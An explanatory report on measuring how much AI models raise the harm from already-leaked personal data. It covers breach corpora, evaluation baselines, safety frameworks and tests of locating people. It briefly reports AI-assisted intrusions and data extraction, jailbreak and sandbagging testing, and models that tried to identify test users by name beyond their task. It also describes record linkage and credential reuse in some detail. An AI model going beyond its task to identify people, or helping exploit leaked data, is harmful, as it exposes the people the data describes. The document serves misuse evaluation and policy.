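# How to measure misuse uplift when AI makes already-leaked data usable

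## Leaked data, and what uplift means

Leaked data is personal or confidential information that has escaped the control of whoever held it. Some comes from break-ins at companies, some from malicious software on home computers, and some from databases left open by mistake. Copies then pass between forums, buyers and messaging channels for years. A breach corpus is a collection of records, stolen from organisations or exposed by them, that third parties now hold. The latent stockpile is the leaked data that misusers could get but have not yet used to cause harm.

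Using leaked data takes a lot of reading and sorting, which language models can do at low cost. Misuse uplift is the extra harm or success an actor achieves with an AI system compared with the best alternative without it. It is hard to measure for leaked data because harm can rise even when no new data is stolen and the AI system has no skill that a human expert lacks.

### The main kinds of leaked data

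Company databases are the most familiar kind of leaked data. An intruder copies a business's or agency's customer records, which are in a consistent format and often include identifiers that people keep for life. Each database holds only what one organisation recorded about a person. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which describes operations the company caught using its Claude models, gives several examples. At one technology provider, intruders copied over a terabyte, in which there were millions of payment card records and several hundred thousand national identity numbers. At an airline, they reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records.

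Password compilations combine email addresses and passwords from many older breaches of company databases, without most of the original context. Compilers sell them to people who try the same pairs on other websites, a practice known as credential stuffing. In *2 Billion Email Addresses Were Exposed*, Troy Hunt describes loading a compilation of 1,957,476,021 unique addresses and 1.3 billion unique passwords into Have I Been Pwned, his service for telling people which leaks contain their address. Hunt asked a handful of subscribers about the passwords listed against them. Several recognised passwords they had last used ten or more years ago, two found a password that still opened active accounts, and some found a password they did not recognise.

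A stealer log holds the passwords, cookies and browsing data that malicious software has copied from one infected device. Unlike a company database, which covers many people at one service, it covers one person across many services. *Tracking What Works* (2026), a study of the lures that trick victims into installing such software, used 53,896 logs that also included details of each machine and a list of its files. The cookies can be more useful than the passwords because many websites treat a session cookie as proof that the user has already logged in. Europol's *Steal, Deal and Repeat* (2025) notes that these cookies often stay valid for a long time. In early 2025 Hunt sent one subscriber the 1,100-odd rows listed under his email address in a large stealer-log collection. Hunt could tell from the website names alone that the man was based in Germany, drove a Mercedes and probably liked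 whisky. That collection contained only websites, email addresses and passwords, so the data that circulates as stealer logs may be much less complete than what the software originally copied.

The least organized leaked data comes from extortion groups. Ransomware gangs used to encrypt a victim's files and sell back the key, but Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) reports a continuing shift towards threatening to publish the files instead. They usually post the threat on a leak site, which *DarkBERT* (2023) describes as a page that exposes victims and threatens to release the data of those who do not cooperate. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) observes that the gangs use fairly simple techniques to choose what to release, and often threaten to publish several gigabytes of possibly sensitive files. Such a dump has no columns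 or index, and a scanned passport may be in an email attachment among unrelated files.

Public records, such as court judgments and property registers, are open by law, and an office is responsible for their accuracy. They are widely used in open-source intelligence (OSINT), the gathering and analysis of publicly available information. Data brokers are companies that collect and buy personal information, merge it into profiles and sell those profiles, so their customers pay to have the merging already done. Leaked data usually has not been merged this way, and nobody is responsible for its accuracy, but it can include things that registers and brokers do not offer, such as working passwords and private correspondence. The overlap between these sources matters for measuring uplift, because a leak adds little if a fraudster could have bought the same address and date of birth from a broker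 for a dollar.

### Why a record can circulate for years unused

Before a leaked record can hurt the person it describes, someone must find it, clean it, join it to other records and act on it. Finding the record is often the easy part. Criminal forums advertise leaks, and the collection Hunt processed in early 2025 came from a Telegram channel that gave away files to attract paying subscribers.

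Cleaning the data took Hunt a month. The channel had published 744 files, totaling 1.5 terabytes and 23 billion rows. He first tried to remove the duplicates in a cloud database, which ran on 80 processor cores for days without finishing. He then wrote his own programs, which cut the rows to 9.7 billion valid lines and eventually to 493 million new pairs of website and email address. *We're Backfilling and Cleaning Stealer Logs in Have I Been Pwned* reports that he later removed another 13.6% of the table, misleading entries in which the only website listed for an email address was the address's own domain. These entries most likely appeared because someone had mixed ordinary password lists in with the stealer logs.

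A criminal would not always need to do this much work. Hunt was building a service that had to work for every row, whereas a thief who wants the customers of one bank can search the raw text for that bank and ignore the rest. Ordinary code did the reduction, with no language model reading the rows, so much of bulk cleaning was already easy for anyone who could program.

Joining datasets, also called record linkage, means deciding which records in them describe the same person. This is trivial when the records share an email address, but can be very hard when a surname has changed or a postal address is old. Linkage methods are judged by precision, the share of claimed matches that are correct, and recall, the share of true matches that the method finds. An analyst who accepts only matches they are sure of will have high precision and low recall.

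Carlini and colleagues locate the main obstacle in the last step, acting. They write the value of an attack to a criminal as the profit per victim, times the number of victims, minus the cost of developing the attack. Because the upfront cost is large, attackers need many victims, too many to study individually. They can either tailor attacks to a few valuable targets or use one method on everyone. Ransomware takes the second approach, encrypting everything because nearly everyone wants their files back, although any given victim's disk may hold something worth far more to the extortionist than the ransom.

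The term "unused" needs some care, because some leaked records have already been used heavily. ASIS's *Fraud Now Fastest Growing Area Organized Crime*, an article from an association of security professionals, quotes Europol's finding that criminals often sell stolen data on to others, who then exploit the same victims again. A record can also be used up for one purpose but still be useful for another. For example, automated tools may have tried a leaked password on every major website years ago, while nobody has read the private messages that leaked with it.

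### Practical obscurity

American law calls the protection that this labour gives "practical obscurity". Information has it when it is not secret but is hard to find and assemble. The term comes from *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, a 1989 US Supreme Court case.

*Electronic Access to Information and the Privacy Paradox* (Davis, 2001) describes a case in which a journalist used the Freedom of Information Act to ask the FBI for the "rap sheet", or criminal history record, of a businessman named Charles Medico. The FBI refused on privacy grounds. An appeals court sided with the journalist, reasoning that the government could claim no privacy interest in a compilation when local agencies would release the same entries as public records. The Supreme Court reversed that decision, citing the "vast difference" between records that a diligent searcher might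 find in courthouses and police stations around the country and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". According to *Privacy Protection Under the Supreme Court's Reporters Committee Decision* (1989), the U.S. Department of Justice's guidance to federal agencies on the ruling, a fact could now be protected even if it had limited public availability.

Davis dislikes the doctrine. He argues that, taken literally, it makes a public document private merely because it is hard to locate. He also repeats a scenario from Harry Hammitt, a specialist in freedom-of-information law, in which a news organisation legally builds the same database itself by sending reporters to every courthouse and typing up what they find. The scenario has some force as an objection to the ruling. It also shows that practical obscurity consists of the labour needed to collect the records.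 Anyone who can pay for that labour can remove the protection, and more people can do so if it costs less.

Leaked data differs legally from public data because the people it describes never had to accept that anyone could see it, but the same economics apply. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) gives a small example with public data, in which ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's pet cat in a comment in a web page's code. Pet names are common answers to password-recovery questions. The paper also surveys 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and finds that this kind of gathering, inference of personal attributes, and leaks through AI agents together received less than 8% of the attention.

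### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is measured against what the same actor could do with the same data and conventional tools but no language model. Comparing the model with no tool overstates uplift, as an experiment by Carlini and colleagues shows. They searched for passwords in the Enron emails, half a million messages from 150 employees of the American energy company. A conventional tool for detecting sensitive data found slightly more than 300, with a precision just below 70%, while a language model found over 600, with a precision above 95%. An evaluator who ignored the conventional tool would credit the model with all 600, even though the actor could have found roughly half of them without the model.

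The conventional tool was also far cheaper, at $1.50 for the whole archive against $60 to $100 for the most economical language models. By the paper's calculation, a language model was worth its extra cost only if a password was worth more than 40 cents. These prices are from May 2025, and the paper notes that a small later model had beaten the original GPT-4's precision at a hundredth of the price. The right baseline also depends on the task. The researchers' model found an executive's affair with another employee, and no standard search pattern exists for that. The alternative for that task is to have a person read the email, which costs much more than $100.

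Anthropic looks at uplift in terms of speed, scale and depth, which are roughly how fast an operation moves, how many victims it reaches and how much it gets from each. On speed, Anthropic reports that an intruder went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. On scale, one group broke into a software provider and extracted the data of roughly 200 of its customers. Depth covers an operator's ability to make sense of unfamiliar systems and files. For example, a Russian espionage actor had AI extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen material, and a lone hacktivist built "fafsearch", a search engine over breach dumps.

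The three headings are useful because each can change without the others. The cases are weaker as measurement, because Anthropic compares what it saw with its own judgement of what such campaigns would have required a year earlier, and had no matched group of criminals working without AI. It also describes uplift as both a boost in capability and additional harm, but an operator may gain a great deal of capability and still find nothing worth stealing. Anthropic itself cautions that several of the most serious compromises came from operations in which a human directed every step, which also suggests that capability and harm can differ.

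### Doing a known thing more cheaply

None of the cyber operations in Anthropic's account depended on an entirely new technique. Labour became cheaper, which made previously marginal targets worth attacking. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction for deanonymisation, which means finding the real identity behind a record or account that carries no name. The models in the paper relied on signals that a skilled investigator would also recognise, but did so at lower cost.

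Lower cost alone can be enough for uplift, as an invented example shows. Suppose a leak describes 100,000 people, and a specialist can assemble and assess one person's records for $20. A thousand of them are company directors, easy to pick out by job title, and each is worth $50 on average to a fraudster. The other 99,000 are worth $5 each, so the specialist targets only the directors. Now suppose a language model does the work no better than the specialist, but for 50 cents a person. Everyone in the leak becomes worth targeting, so the number of targets rises from 1,000 to 100,000 and the expected takings rise from $50,000 to $545,000.

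A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help someone do, something seriously harmful. An evaluation that tested only whether the model could outdo the specialist would find no uplift in this example. Harm also need not rise smoothly as cost falls. A drop from $20 to $6 would have left the 99,000 as safe as before, but a further drop to $4 makes them all targets. Another step may also limit how many people are harmed, such as cash-out, where a criminal turns access or data into spendable money. If the fraudster's accomplices can handle only 2,000 victims, cheaper reading does not help with the remaining 98,000.

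All of this has to go into a threat model, a structured account of who could cause a harm, by what steps, at what cost and how often. The difficult part for an evaluator is working out how much of the harm comes from the model, how much from the data, and how much only from having the two together. Suppose that out of every 1,000 attempted frauds, 10 succeed when the fraudster has neither leaked data nor a language model, 40 with the data alone, 20 with the model alone and 100 with both. The data alone adds 30 successes, the model alone adds 10, and having both adds 90, so 50 of those 90 happen only when the fraudster has both. For someone who already holds the data, the model's uplift is 60, but a test that left the data out would have put it at 10.

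## What current dangerous-capability evaluations measure and leave out

Large AI companies run dangerous-capability evaluations on powerful models before releasing them. Each company's safety framework sets out which harms to test for, how severe those harms must be, and what the company will do once a model can cause them. A company may run other tests, but results on harms outside the framework are much less likely to delay a release.

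### Which harms the frameworks track

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). It counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches the "High" level in any of these areas until it has reduced the risk enough, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development.

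This text dates from April 2025, but OpenAI was still applying it in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* (2026) placed the Astra model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a rewrite is under way. The plans in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cover monitoring, alignment and security, and include no new category of harm.

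Cybersecurity is the area closest to leaked data. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in this area if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the search for exploitable software flaws. OpenAI worries that such a model could increase the volume of existing cyberattacks, so it already accepts that more of a known crime can be a severe risk. But both kinds of automation involve breaking into systems, which a fraudster sorting through files that someone else stole years ago doesn't need to do.

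OpenAI also keeps a list of Research Categories for capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet its criteria for tracking. The five categories include nuclear and radiological threats, and sandbagging, in which a model performs differently on a test than in real use. None concerns personal data, although the list would be a natural place for a plausible harm that nobody yet knows how to measure well.

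Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July 2026, as a voluntary framework for mitigating catastrophic risks. The first version worked much like OpenAI's. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that it tied each level of capability to required safeguards, and that Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. The current version centres on a roadmap of safety work and on Risk Reports, with rules for publishing the reports and having outsiders review them. Anthropic could discuss leaked data in a Risk Report, but the policy's focus on catastrophic risks gives it little reason to, unless it expects many small frauds to add up to a catastrophe.

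Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, addresses severe risks from the high-impact capabilities of frontier models. It relies on Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model without safeguards could pose such a risk. Version 3.0 applied them to three kinds of misuse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind (2025) says it sharpened the definitions to identify the threats that need the most rigorous governance, so they are unlikely to cover ordinary fraud. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, these improve the framework, but it still depends on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

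Developers of the most capable models can use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarises how the company follows the code and also serves as its compliance document under California's law on frontier AI. It covers cyber offence, the four kinds of weapons above, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its severity threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses is far lower than the Preparedness Framework's, but the harm has to arise from "a single incident".

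Those figures come from California's law. The AI Act has no such figures, and it defines systemic risk partly by effects on fundamental rights, which in EU law include the protection of personal data. A European regulator could therefore argue that mass exploitation of leaked data is a systemic risk, even though it is not one of the four risks OpenAI lists. OpenAI's description of loss of control mentions extortion and theft, but only as crimes a model commits on its own. Using a model to extort thousands of people named in a leak fits none of the four categories well, unless the campaign also counts as a large-scale cyberattack.

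### Whether cheaper misuse is "net new"

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. An outcome is net new if people cannot currently achieve it with existing tools and without frontier AI, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". Old crimes that exploit leaked data, such as identity fraud and blackmail, can therefore count as net new if AI makes them cheaper, extends them to more people, or lets less skilled people commit them.

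Whether an outcome counts as net new then depends largely on how the evaluator describes it. "A fraudster opens a bank account in a stranger's name" is not net new, but "One person without technical training assesses everything leaked about 100,000 people for 50 cents each" could well be, if the same work used to cost $20 a person. Almost any outcome becomes new if the description is detailed enough, since nobody could previously achieve it for exactly that price. The evaluator should therefore have to show that the outcome is also severe under the same description. A drop from 50 cents to 49 may be new, but it would fail this test because it does not make anyone noticeably worse off.

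The criterion also suggests 2021 as the date for the existing tools. If each model is only slightly better than the one before it, comparing successive models will show little uplift each time, while comparison with a fixed date will show the total. But more data has leaked since 2021, so comparing a fraudster who has 2021 tools and 2021 leaks with one who has a current model and current leaks would credit the model with harm that comes from newer thefts. The evaluator should give both fraudsters the same leaks and change only the tools.

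Severity is a much bigger obstacle. Suppose each victim loses $500. Reaching the $200 billion threshold would take 400 million victims, while reaching $1 billion would take only 2 million. A thousand unconnected fraudsters could cause $1 billion in losses if each took $1 million from 2,000 people, but their combined harm would not count under the single-incident wording.

The last criterion, that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable, gives a mixed result. A harm meets it if people feel the harm immediately or if no feasible measure could remedy it. Banks can refund a fraudulent payment and replace a card, but nobody can make a medical history private again after a blackmailer has published it. An evaluator could therefore reasonably argue that some exposures meet four of the five criteria, including net new, but those exposures could still fail the severity criterion.

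### What a system card measures

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document describing the model and the tests it ran. A recent example is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a model at the highest cybersecurity level. Its tests for everyday misuse mostly measure whether the model behaves acceptably. In one set, OpenAI runs difficult conversations representative of real use through the model without the surrounding safeguards and records how often the responses break OpenAI's policies. Another set covers agentic tasks, in which the model takes actions as well as answering. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests in these tasks, including requests to commit fraud, more safely than its predecessor.

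The card also reports tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's training to refuse. One test uses a fixed set of attacks on biology, violence and cybersecurity. In a harder version, an automated attacker adapts to the model's answers over several turns, and the score depends on whether those answers could meaningfully facilitate the harm. This comes closer to measuring assistance, but OpenAI is still testing how well the model resists an attacker, not how much the attacker would gain.

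Refusal tests are useful for leaked data only when the model can recognise the request as harmful. Matching two customer tables by name and address is an ordinary office task, and the tables may show no sign of being stolen. A model could score very well at refusing fraud requests and still do this work for a fraudster who never mentions fraud. A model that often agrees to help might also add very little, because the fraudster's existing software does the job just as well.

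OpenAI says it filtered Astra's training data, partly to reduce personal information. Filtering lowers the chance that the model reproduces someone's details from its training data, but does not affect what the model can do with a file a user supplies.

### Anthropic's tests of finding people

The published evaluation closest to the misuse of leaked data is Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026). Half of it concerns software for drones. The other half tests whether models can work out who people are and where they live from fragments of information, which is the job of analysts whom intelligence agencies call targeters. Anthropic's reason for running these tests resembles the idea of practical obscurity. It argues that much of people's protection from targeting comes from the cost of analysts' labour, because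 the data itself is often freely available or cheap to buy.

Anthropic sells its Claude models in tiers, with Haiku the smallest, then Sonnet and Opus, and the Fable and Mythos models at the top. The evaluation covered Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, along with two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, which have open weights that anyone can download and run. GLM 5.2 was included in at least the test using written posts.

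One test asked models to link accounts on different platforms that belonged to the same person, and then to sort the people into categories, such as targets of interest and their close associates. Anthropic used a model to generate the social media posts, which were set in fictional protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. Of the 200 tasks, 68 were easy, 68 were medium and 64 were hard. Harder tasks had more accounts and thinner evidence. Mythos Preview did best at both linking and sorting. Kimi K3 roughly matched the best models at linking on easy and medium tasks but fell behind on hard ones, where the invented people took more care to hide. It matched Mythos 5 and Opus 5 at sorting.

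Anthropic scored this test by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. F1 gives the two equal weight, but they may not matter equally to a misuser. A model with 90% precision and 50% recall gets an F1 of 0.64, and so does one with 50% precision and 90% recall. The consequences for a blackmailer would be very different, since the first model would miss half of the possible victims and the second would lead him to write to the wrong person half the time.

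The human comparison for linking is an estimate of reading time. A median task contained about 37,000 words, which Anthropic estimates would take an analyst two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview finished its whole assessment in about 11 minutes. No analyst did the tasks, so the comparison shows that the model is faster but not whether it is as accurate. Anthropic also warns that the generated posts are repetitive and unnatural, and treats the scores as a comparison between models, not a forecast of real performance.

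The other two tests used real data. In one, models had to work out where about 6,000 Flickr photographs were taken, without tools, reverse image search or the location data in the files. In the other, models were given a week of posts from each of 1,697 Twitter users and had to find each user's home, which Anthropic defined as the centre of the small area where the user had posted most often. The posts came from a public research dataset from 2010 that replaced every username with a code, and the models could use a restricted search tool.

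| Model | Photos: median error | Photos: share within 1 km | Posts: median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% | 20.1 km |
| Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% | 20.9 km |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% | 21.7 km |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% | 26.4 km |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% | 31.3 km |

For photographs, Anthropic compared the models with players of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing where a street scene is. The players' results came from 458 duels and were published by Haas and colleagues in 2024. The median error was 151 km for the top 0.01% of players, 174 km for the next division Anthropic cites, and 1,714 km for a more casual one. Both Mythos models did better than all three groups. The comparison is rough because the players saw different images, though they could also move around the scene, which should have made their task easier. A test on photographs from after the models'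 training gave similar results, so memorised images probably do not explain the scores.

The choice of measure also affects how the models compare. Kimi K3, an open model, has almost the same median error as Sonnet 5 but places 1.7 times as many photographs within a kilometre of their true location. The share within a kilometre is probably the more relevant figure, because someone trying to find victims can discard vague answers and act on the precise ones. By that measure, Kimi K3 is much closer to Opus 5 than to Sonnet 5.

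For the written posts, at least one of the six models placed 135 users, or 8%, within a kilometre of home. A misuser with only one model would find fewer. Anthropic judged 23 of the 135 to be mostly lucky guesses, where the model picked the middle of a city and the user happened to live nearby. Another 95 users had mentioned revealing details such as a student hall, a named venue or a postal code. The models located the remaining 17 from less explicit clues, such as slang, local radio and sports teams.

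To check that the models were not remembering this old dataset, Anthropic gave them the coded names of 185 users but none of their posts. No model did better than always guessing New York City. A monitor also blocked any search that contained a coded name or copied a user's words.

The baseline, which always guesses New York, is the weaker part. Its median error on the full test is 727 km, so the models are clearly inferring something, but no competent investigator would work that way. A simple program that looks up place names in a list might locate many of the 95 users who mentioned a street or a postal code. If it did, the models' uplift at close range would come mainly from the 17 users, about 1% of the total, who gave subtler clues. Anthropic did not run that comparison, and it states that it did not measure uplift directly.

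The scores may also be too low. Anthropic restricted searching to protect the users, and it expects models with open web access and several rounds of work to locate people more accurately. The models often tried to identify users by name even though the task was only to locate them. In one case, a user had posted a memorial that included a grandmother's surname, and both Mythos models searched surname or genealogy records. They found the right metropolitan area for the family but placed the user 87 to 95 km from their actual home.

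A misuser with a breach corpus would often have no need to infer a home address from slang, because leaked customer records often state it. It is harder to tell whether the address is current, whether two records describe the same person, and whether that person is worth targeting. The linking test is relevant to matching records, but its accounts contain posts, not the misspelt names, reused passwords and old telephone numbers found in leaks. Anthropic also reports no cost per person found, which is needed to test its argument that cheap labour removes people's protection.

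### The models that misusers actually use

Anthropic's tests covered several model tiers. This matters because Anthropic separately reports that cases of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026 involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only case involving Fable or Mythos was one of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs).

This could have several explanations. Anthropic says that safeguards greatly reduce what its top tier will do in harmful cyber tasks. Price and availability may also matter. Criminals sometimes use whatever access they can steal, and one group spent about three weeks using an AI key taken from a victim's software supplier. The cases are also not a random sample, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones it had found, and misuse it failed to detect could have a different pattern. Still, they show that people can do serious harm without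 the strongest model.

Testing the strongest available model is a sensible way to rule out a danger, because if that model cannot link a set of records, a weaker one probably cannot either. If it succeeds, though, evaluators learn little from the test about how cheaply someone could do the same thing. Suppose a correct profile is worth $1 to a fraudster. A top model gets 95% of profiles right at $2 each, and a small model gets 85% right at 10 cents each. The fraudster loses an average of $1.05 per profile with the top model and makes 75 cents with the small one, so an evaluator who tested only the top model would wrongly conclude that the fraud is unprofitable.

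For leaked data, an evaluator should look for the cheapest model that does the job well enough, and repeat the test when prices fall as well as when a new model comes out. The test should include open models, because a company cannot suspend a user who runs a downloaded model on their own computer. GLM 5.2 had a median error of 31.0 km on Anthropic's written posts, almost the same as Sonnet 5's, so at least some of these skills are no longer confined to the leading companies.

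### Should the frameworks cover this kind of harm?

OpenAI narrowed its safety framework in April 2025, when it stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025). It does cover harmful manipulation in a later document written to meet its legal duties, but argues there that monitoring after release may address the risk better than testing before release. OpenAI could make much the same argument about leaked data.

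There are good reasons for a narrow scope. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. At the Critical level, its framework also requires it to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, and few people would want that because a model made account fraud cheaper. A company can also learn from fraud as it occurs, by finding the accounts responsible and improving its filters, but it cannot safely learn about engineered pandemics that way.

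The case against focusing on catastrophes is that harm spread over many people can be large without looking like one. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi objects that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable threats, and that a threat has to meet every criterion at once. This can miss the misuse of leaked data, which may fail the severity criterion simply because the losses come from thousands of separate criminals. Ordinary abuse policy only partly fills this gap. An abuse team can count the accounts it catches, but it cannot tell from that count how much harm those people would have caused without the model, and it cannot see people using open models.

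The argument for a high bar is a convincing reason not to block releases over fraud, but a much weaker reason not to measure, because a company can run a test without making a release depend on the result. Anthropic published its people-finding scores without setting a threshold. OpenAI could do the same for leaked data by adding it to its Research Categories, which would commit the company to studying the threat without holding back any model.

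Nobody has yet published the evidence needed to decide whether leaked data deserves more than abuse policy. The most useful figure would be an estimate of the yearly losses that occur only because misusers have both leaked data and a model. If even the high end were well below $1 billion, abuse policy would be the right place for the problem. If the estimate ran to tens of billions, the single-incident rule would exclude a harm larger than many it includes. It would also help to know what fraudsters do after a company bans them. Abuse policy works if most give up, but if most switch to an open model and carry on, bans protect hardly anyone outside the company's own service.

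The timing of the harm also matters, because the frameworks mainly control releases. Holding back a model could prevent harm if losses jumped after similar models came out. But delaying one company's strongest model would achieve very little if losses rose gradually as prices fell across the market, even if the total harm were enormous.

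## Taking an inventory of the leaked data

To estimate losses from leaked data, an evaluator first has to know how many people the data describes and how much of it is still usable. News reports usually give the number of records instead, but one person can appear in hundreds of records, and others may appear only in records that are no longer usable.

### The "Mother of All Breaches"

The press gave the name "Mother of All Breaches" (MOAB) to a collection of more than 26 billion records from 4,144 earlier breaches. SpyCloud, a security company that gathers leaked data and sells protection based on it, compared the collection with its own archive. According to SpyCloud's *What We Know About the MOAB Data Leak*, the company already held 94% of it. The part that looked new had about 1.6 billion records from 274 breaches.

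SpyCloud also found duplicated, mislabelled or invented data in at least 30 of the breaches it had not seen before, totalling more than 1.7 billion records. That is more than the 1.6 billion records it counted as new, so it had presumably left much of the bad data out of that count. One file of 10,856,261 records had only 1,667 new ones. All but about 18,000 of the almost 1.5 billion records in a supposed breach of the Chinese company Tencent were copied from another file in the same collection.

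The 94% means that the collection added far less new data than its size suggested. The older records may still be harmful, and the percentage doesn't measure how many people they describe. SpyCloud's archive has more than 500 billion items, about 60 for every person alive, so it must cover the same people many times over.

An inventory should count each leaked record once, however many compilations include it. Double counting is probably the most common error in sizing leaked data. *Measuring the Risk Password Reuse Poses for a University* (Nisenoff, Golla and Ur, 2023) shows how large the error can be. The study used leaked data to guess passwords that staff and students at the University of Chicago had used over twenty years. Adding up the correct guesses from each of 12 compilations gives 53,601. But all the study's sources together produced only 14,161 different correct guesses, so the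 sum counts each one almost four times on average.

### From rows to people

The first step is to delete identical rows, and the second is to count the distinct identifiers that remain, such as email addresses or national identity numbers. ITPro's *Massive Collection #1 leak exposes 773m unique records online* describes a compilation of 2.69 billion rows, which contained 1.16 billion different pairs of email address and password but only 773 million different addresses. Have I Been Pwned's *June 2026 Stealer Logs Data Breach* (2026) describes a collection of stealer logs with hundreds of millions of records but 56 million addresses.

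Some identifiers in leaked data belong to no real person. In *A Cautionary Tale About Data Breach Claims, Verification and Carhartt*, Hunt (2026) describes checking data that an extortion group had published from the American clothing company Carhartt. He first counted 24,876,077 email addresses. The AI agent helping him initially suggested why a workwear brand might have that many customers. It then found that millions of the addresses ended in .edu or .org, which is unusual for a retailer. Many belonged to artificial customers from a standard database test. Their birth years were spread evenly from 1924 to 1992, and a sample of them listed about as many births in Lesotho as in the United States.

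Removing the test files left 13.3 million addresses. Hunt then looked through the list himself and saw patterns the agent had missed, such as employees listed under three versions of the company's domain and closed accounts listed a second time with "deactivate-" in front. The final count was 12,933,413, which is probably still higher than the number of people, because many people have more than one email address.

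The leak from National Public Data, an American background-check company, shows another way to get the count wrong. In 2024 a seller advertised 2.9 billion of the company's records. Hunt (2024), in *Inside the 3 Billion People National Public Data Breach*, sampled 100 million rows and found that only 31% had unique Social Security numbers, which suggested about 899 million numbers in the full data. But the seller claimed that the data covered the populations of the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, which total about 450 million people. The data included dead people, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

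Extrapolation may be part of the problem, because a sample of rows can miss repeats elsewhere in the file. Suppose a file has 1 billion rows describing 100 million people, ten rows each, in random order. A 1% sample has 10 million rows, which describe about 9.56 million different people. Scaling that up gives 956 million people, almost ten times the true number. Sampling people is safer. An analyst can choose 1% of the identifiers at random, find every row that contains one of them, count the distinct identifiers found and multiply by 100.

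| Data | Headline count | Distinct identifiers | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection #1 | 2.69 billion rows | 773 million email addresses | 29% |
| National Public Data | 2.9 billion rows | 899 million Social Security numbers (extrapolated) | 31% |
| Carhartt | 24.9 million email addresses | 12.9 million email addresses | 52% |

The shares vary too much between leaks for an evaluator to apply one standard discount to all of them. Deciding whether two identifiers belong to the same person also requires record linkage, which has its own error rate.

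### Lasting and perishable attributes

Birth dates, national identity numbers and medical histories are lasting attributes because people can't easily change them. Passwords, card numbers and session cookies are perishable because people can replace or cancel them. Home addresses and telephone numbers are in between.

Leaked data that expires, such as passwords, builds up differently from data that lasts, such as identity numbers. Suppose leaks add 10 million working passwords a year, and a fifth of those in circulation stop working each year. The stock will level off at 50 million, because 10 million will then expire each year, as many as leaks add. If leaks also expose the identity numbers of 10 million new people a year, that stock will keep growing until it covers nearly everyone or the people in it start to die.

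Most very large compilations consist mainly of perishable data. Thomas, Li and colleagues (2017) collected 1.92 billion username and password pairs, covering 1.09 billion different usernames, for *Data Breaches, Phishing, or Malware?*, a study of stolen credentials at Google. The leaks exposed a postal address or an IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) for only 3.8% of the people in them. A much smaller leak of payroll files could add more lasting attributes to the stockpile.

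An attribute that doesn't change, such as a birth date, may still be recorded wrongly. Hunt found his own email address in 28 rows of the files attributed to National Public Data. Those rows gave two birth dates for him, in 1936 and 1967, and neither was close to his real one. An evaluator should check a sample for accuracy before counting everyone in a file as exposed.

Expired data can also remain useful, because a password that no longer works may help someone guess the current one. One of the subscribers who helped Hunt check the compilation of two billion addresses had changed an old password by adding two exclamation marks. In the Chicago study, 45% of the correct guesses were variations on a leaked password.

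### How quickly passwords stop working

Thomas and colleagues found 751 million Google users in the leaks they studied, and 6.9% of them had a leaked password that matched their current Google password. The rate was 11.9% for victims of keyloggers, which record what someone types, and 24.8% for victims of phishing, in which a fake login page collects the password. Many of the leaks were already several years old, dating from 2012 to 2014.

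The 6.9% reflects more than decay. The leaked passwords came from other websites, and many of their owners may never have used them at Google. Google had also reset some passwords after earlier leaks. Even a matching password didn't always let a criminal in, because Google blocks or questions logins that look unusual for the user.

Later figures look much higher, partly because they measure something else. At the University of Chicago, the passwords that Nisenoff and colleagues guessed had stayed valid for a median of 6.2 years. Five years after LinkedIn's 2012 breach became public, roughly half of the affected university accounts were still vulnerable. The researchers guessed the current password for 35.5% of the accounts for which they guessed any password, past or present.

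Those figures leave out everyone whose leaked password never worked at the university. The researchers guessed a past or present password for 32.0% of the accounts whose university email address appeared in a breach. If 35.5% of those passwords were also current, about 11% of the people in the leaks had a current password exposed. That is much closer to Google's 6.9%, even though the Chicago guesses included variations of the leaked passwords.

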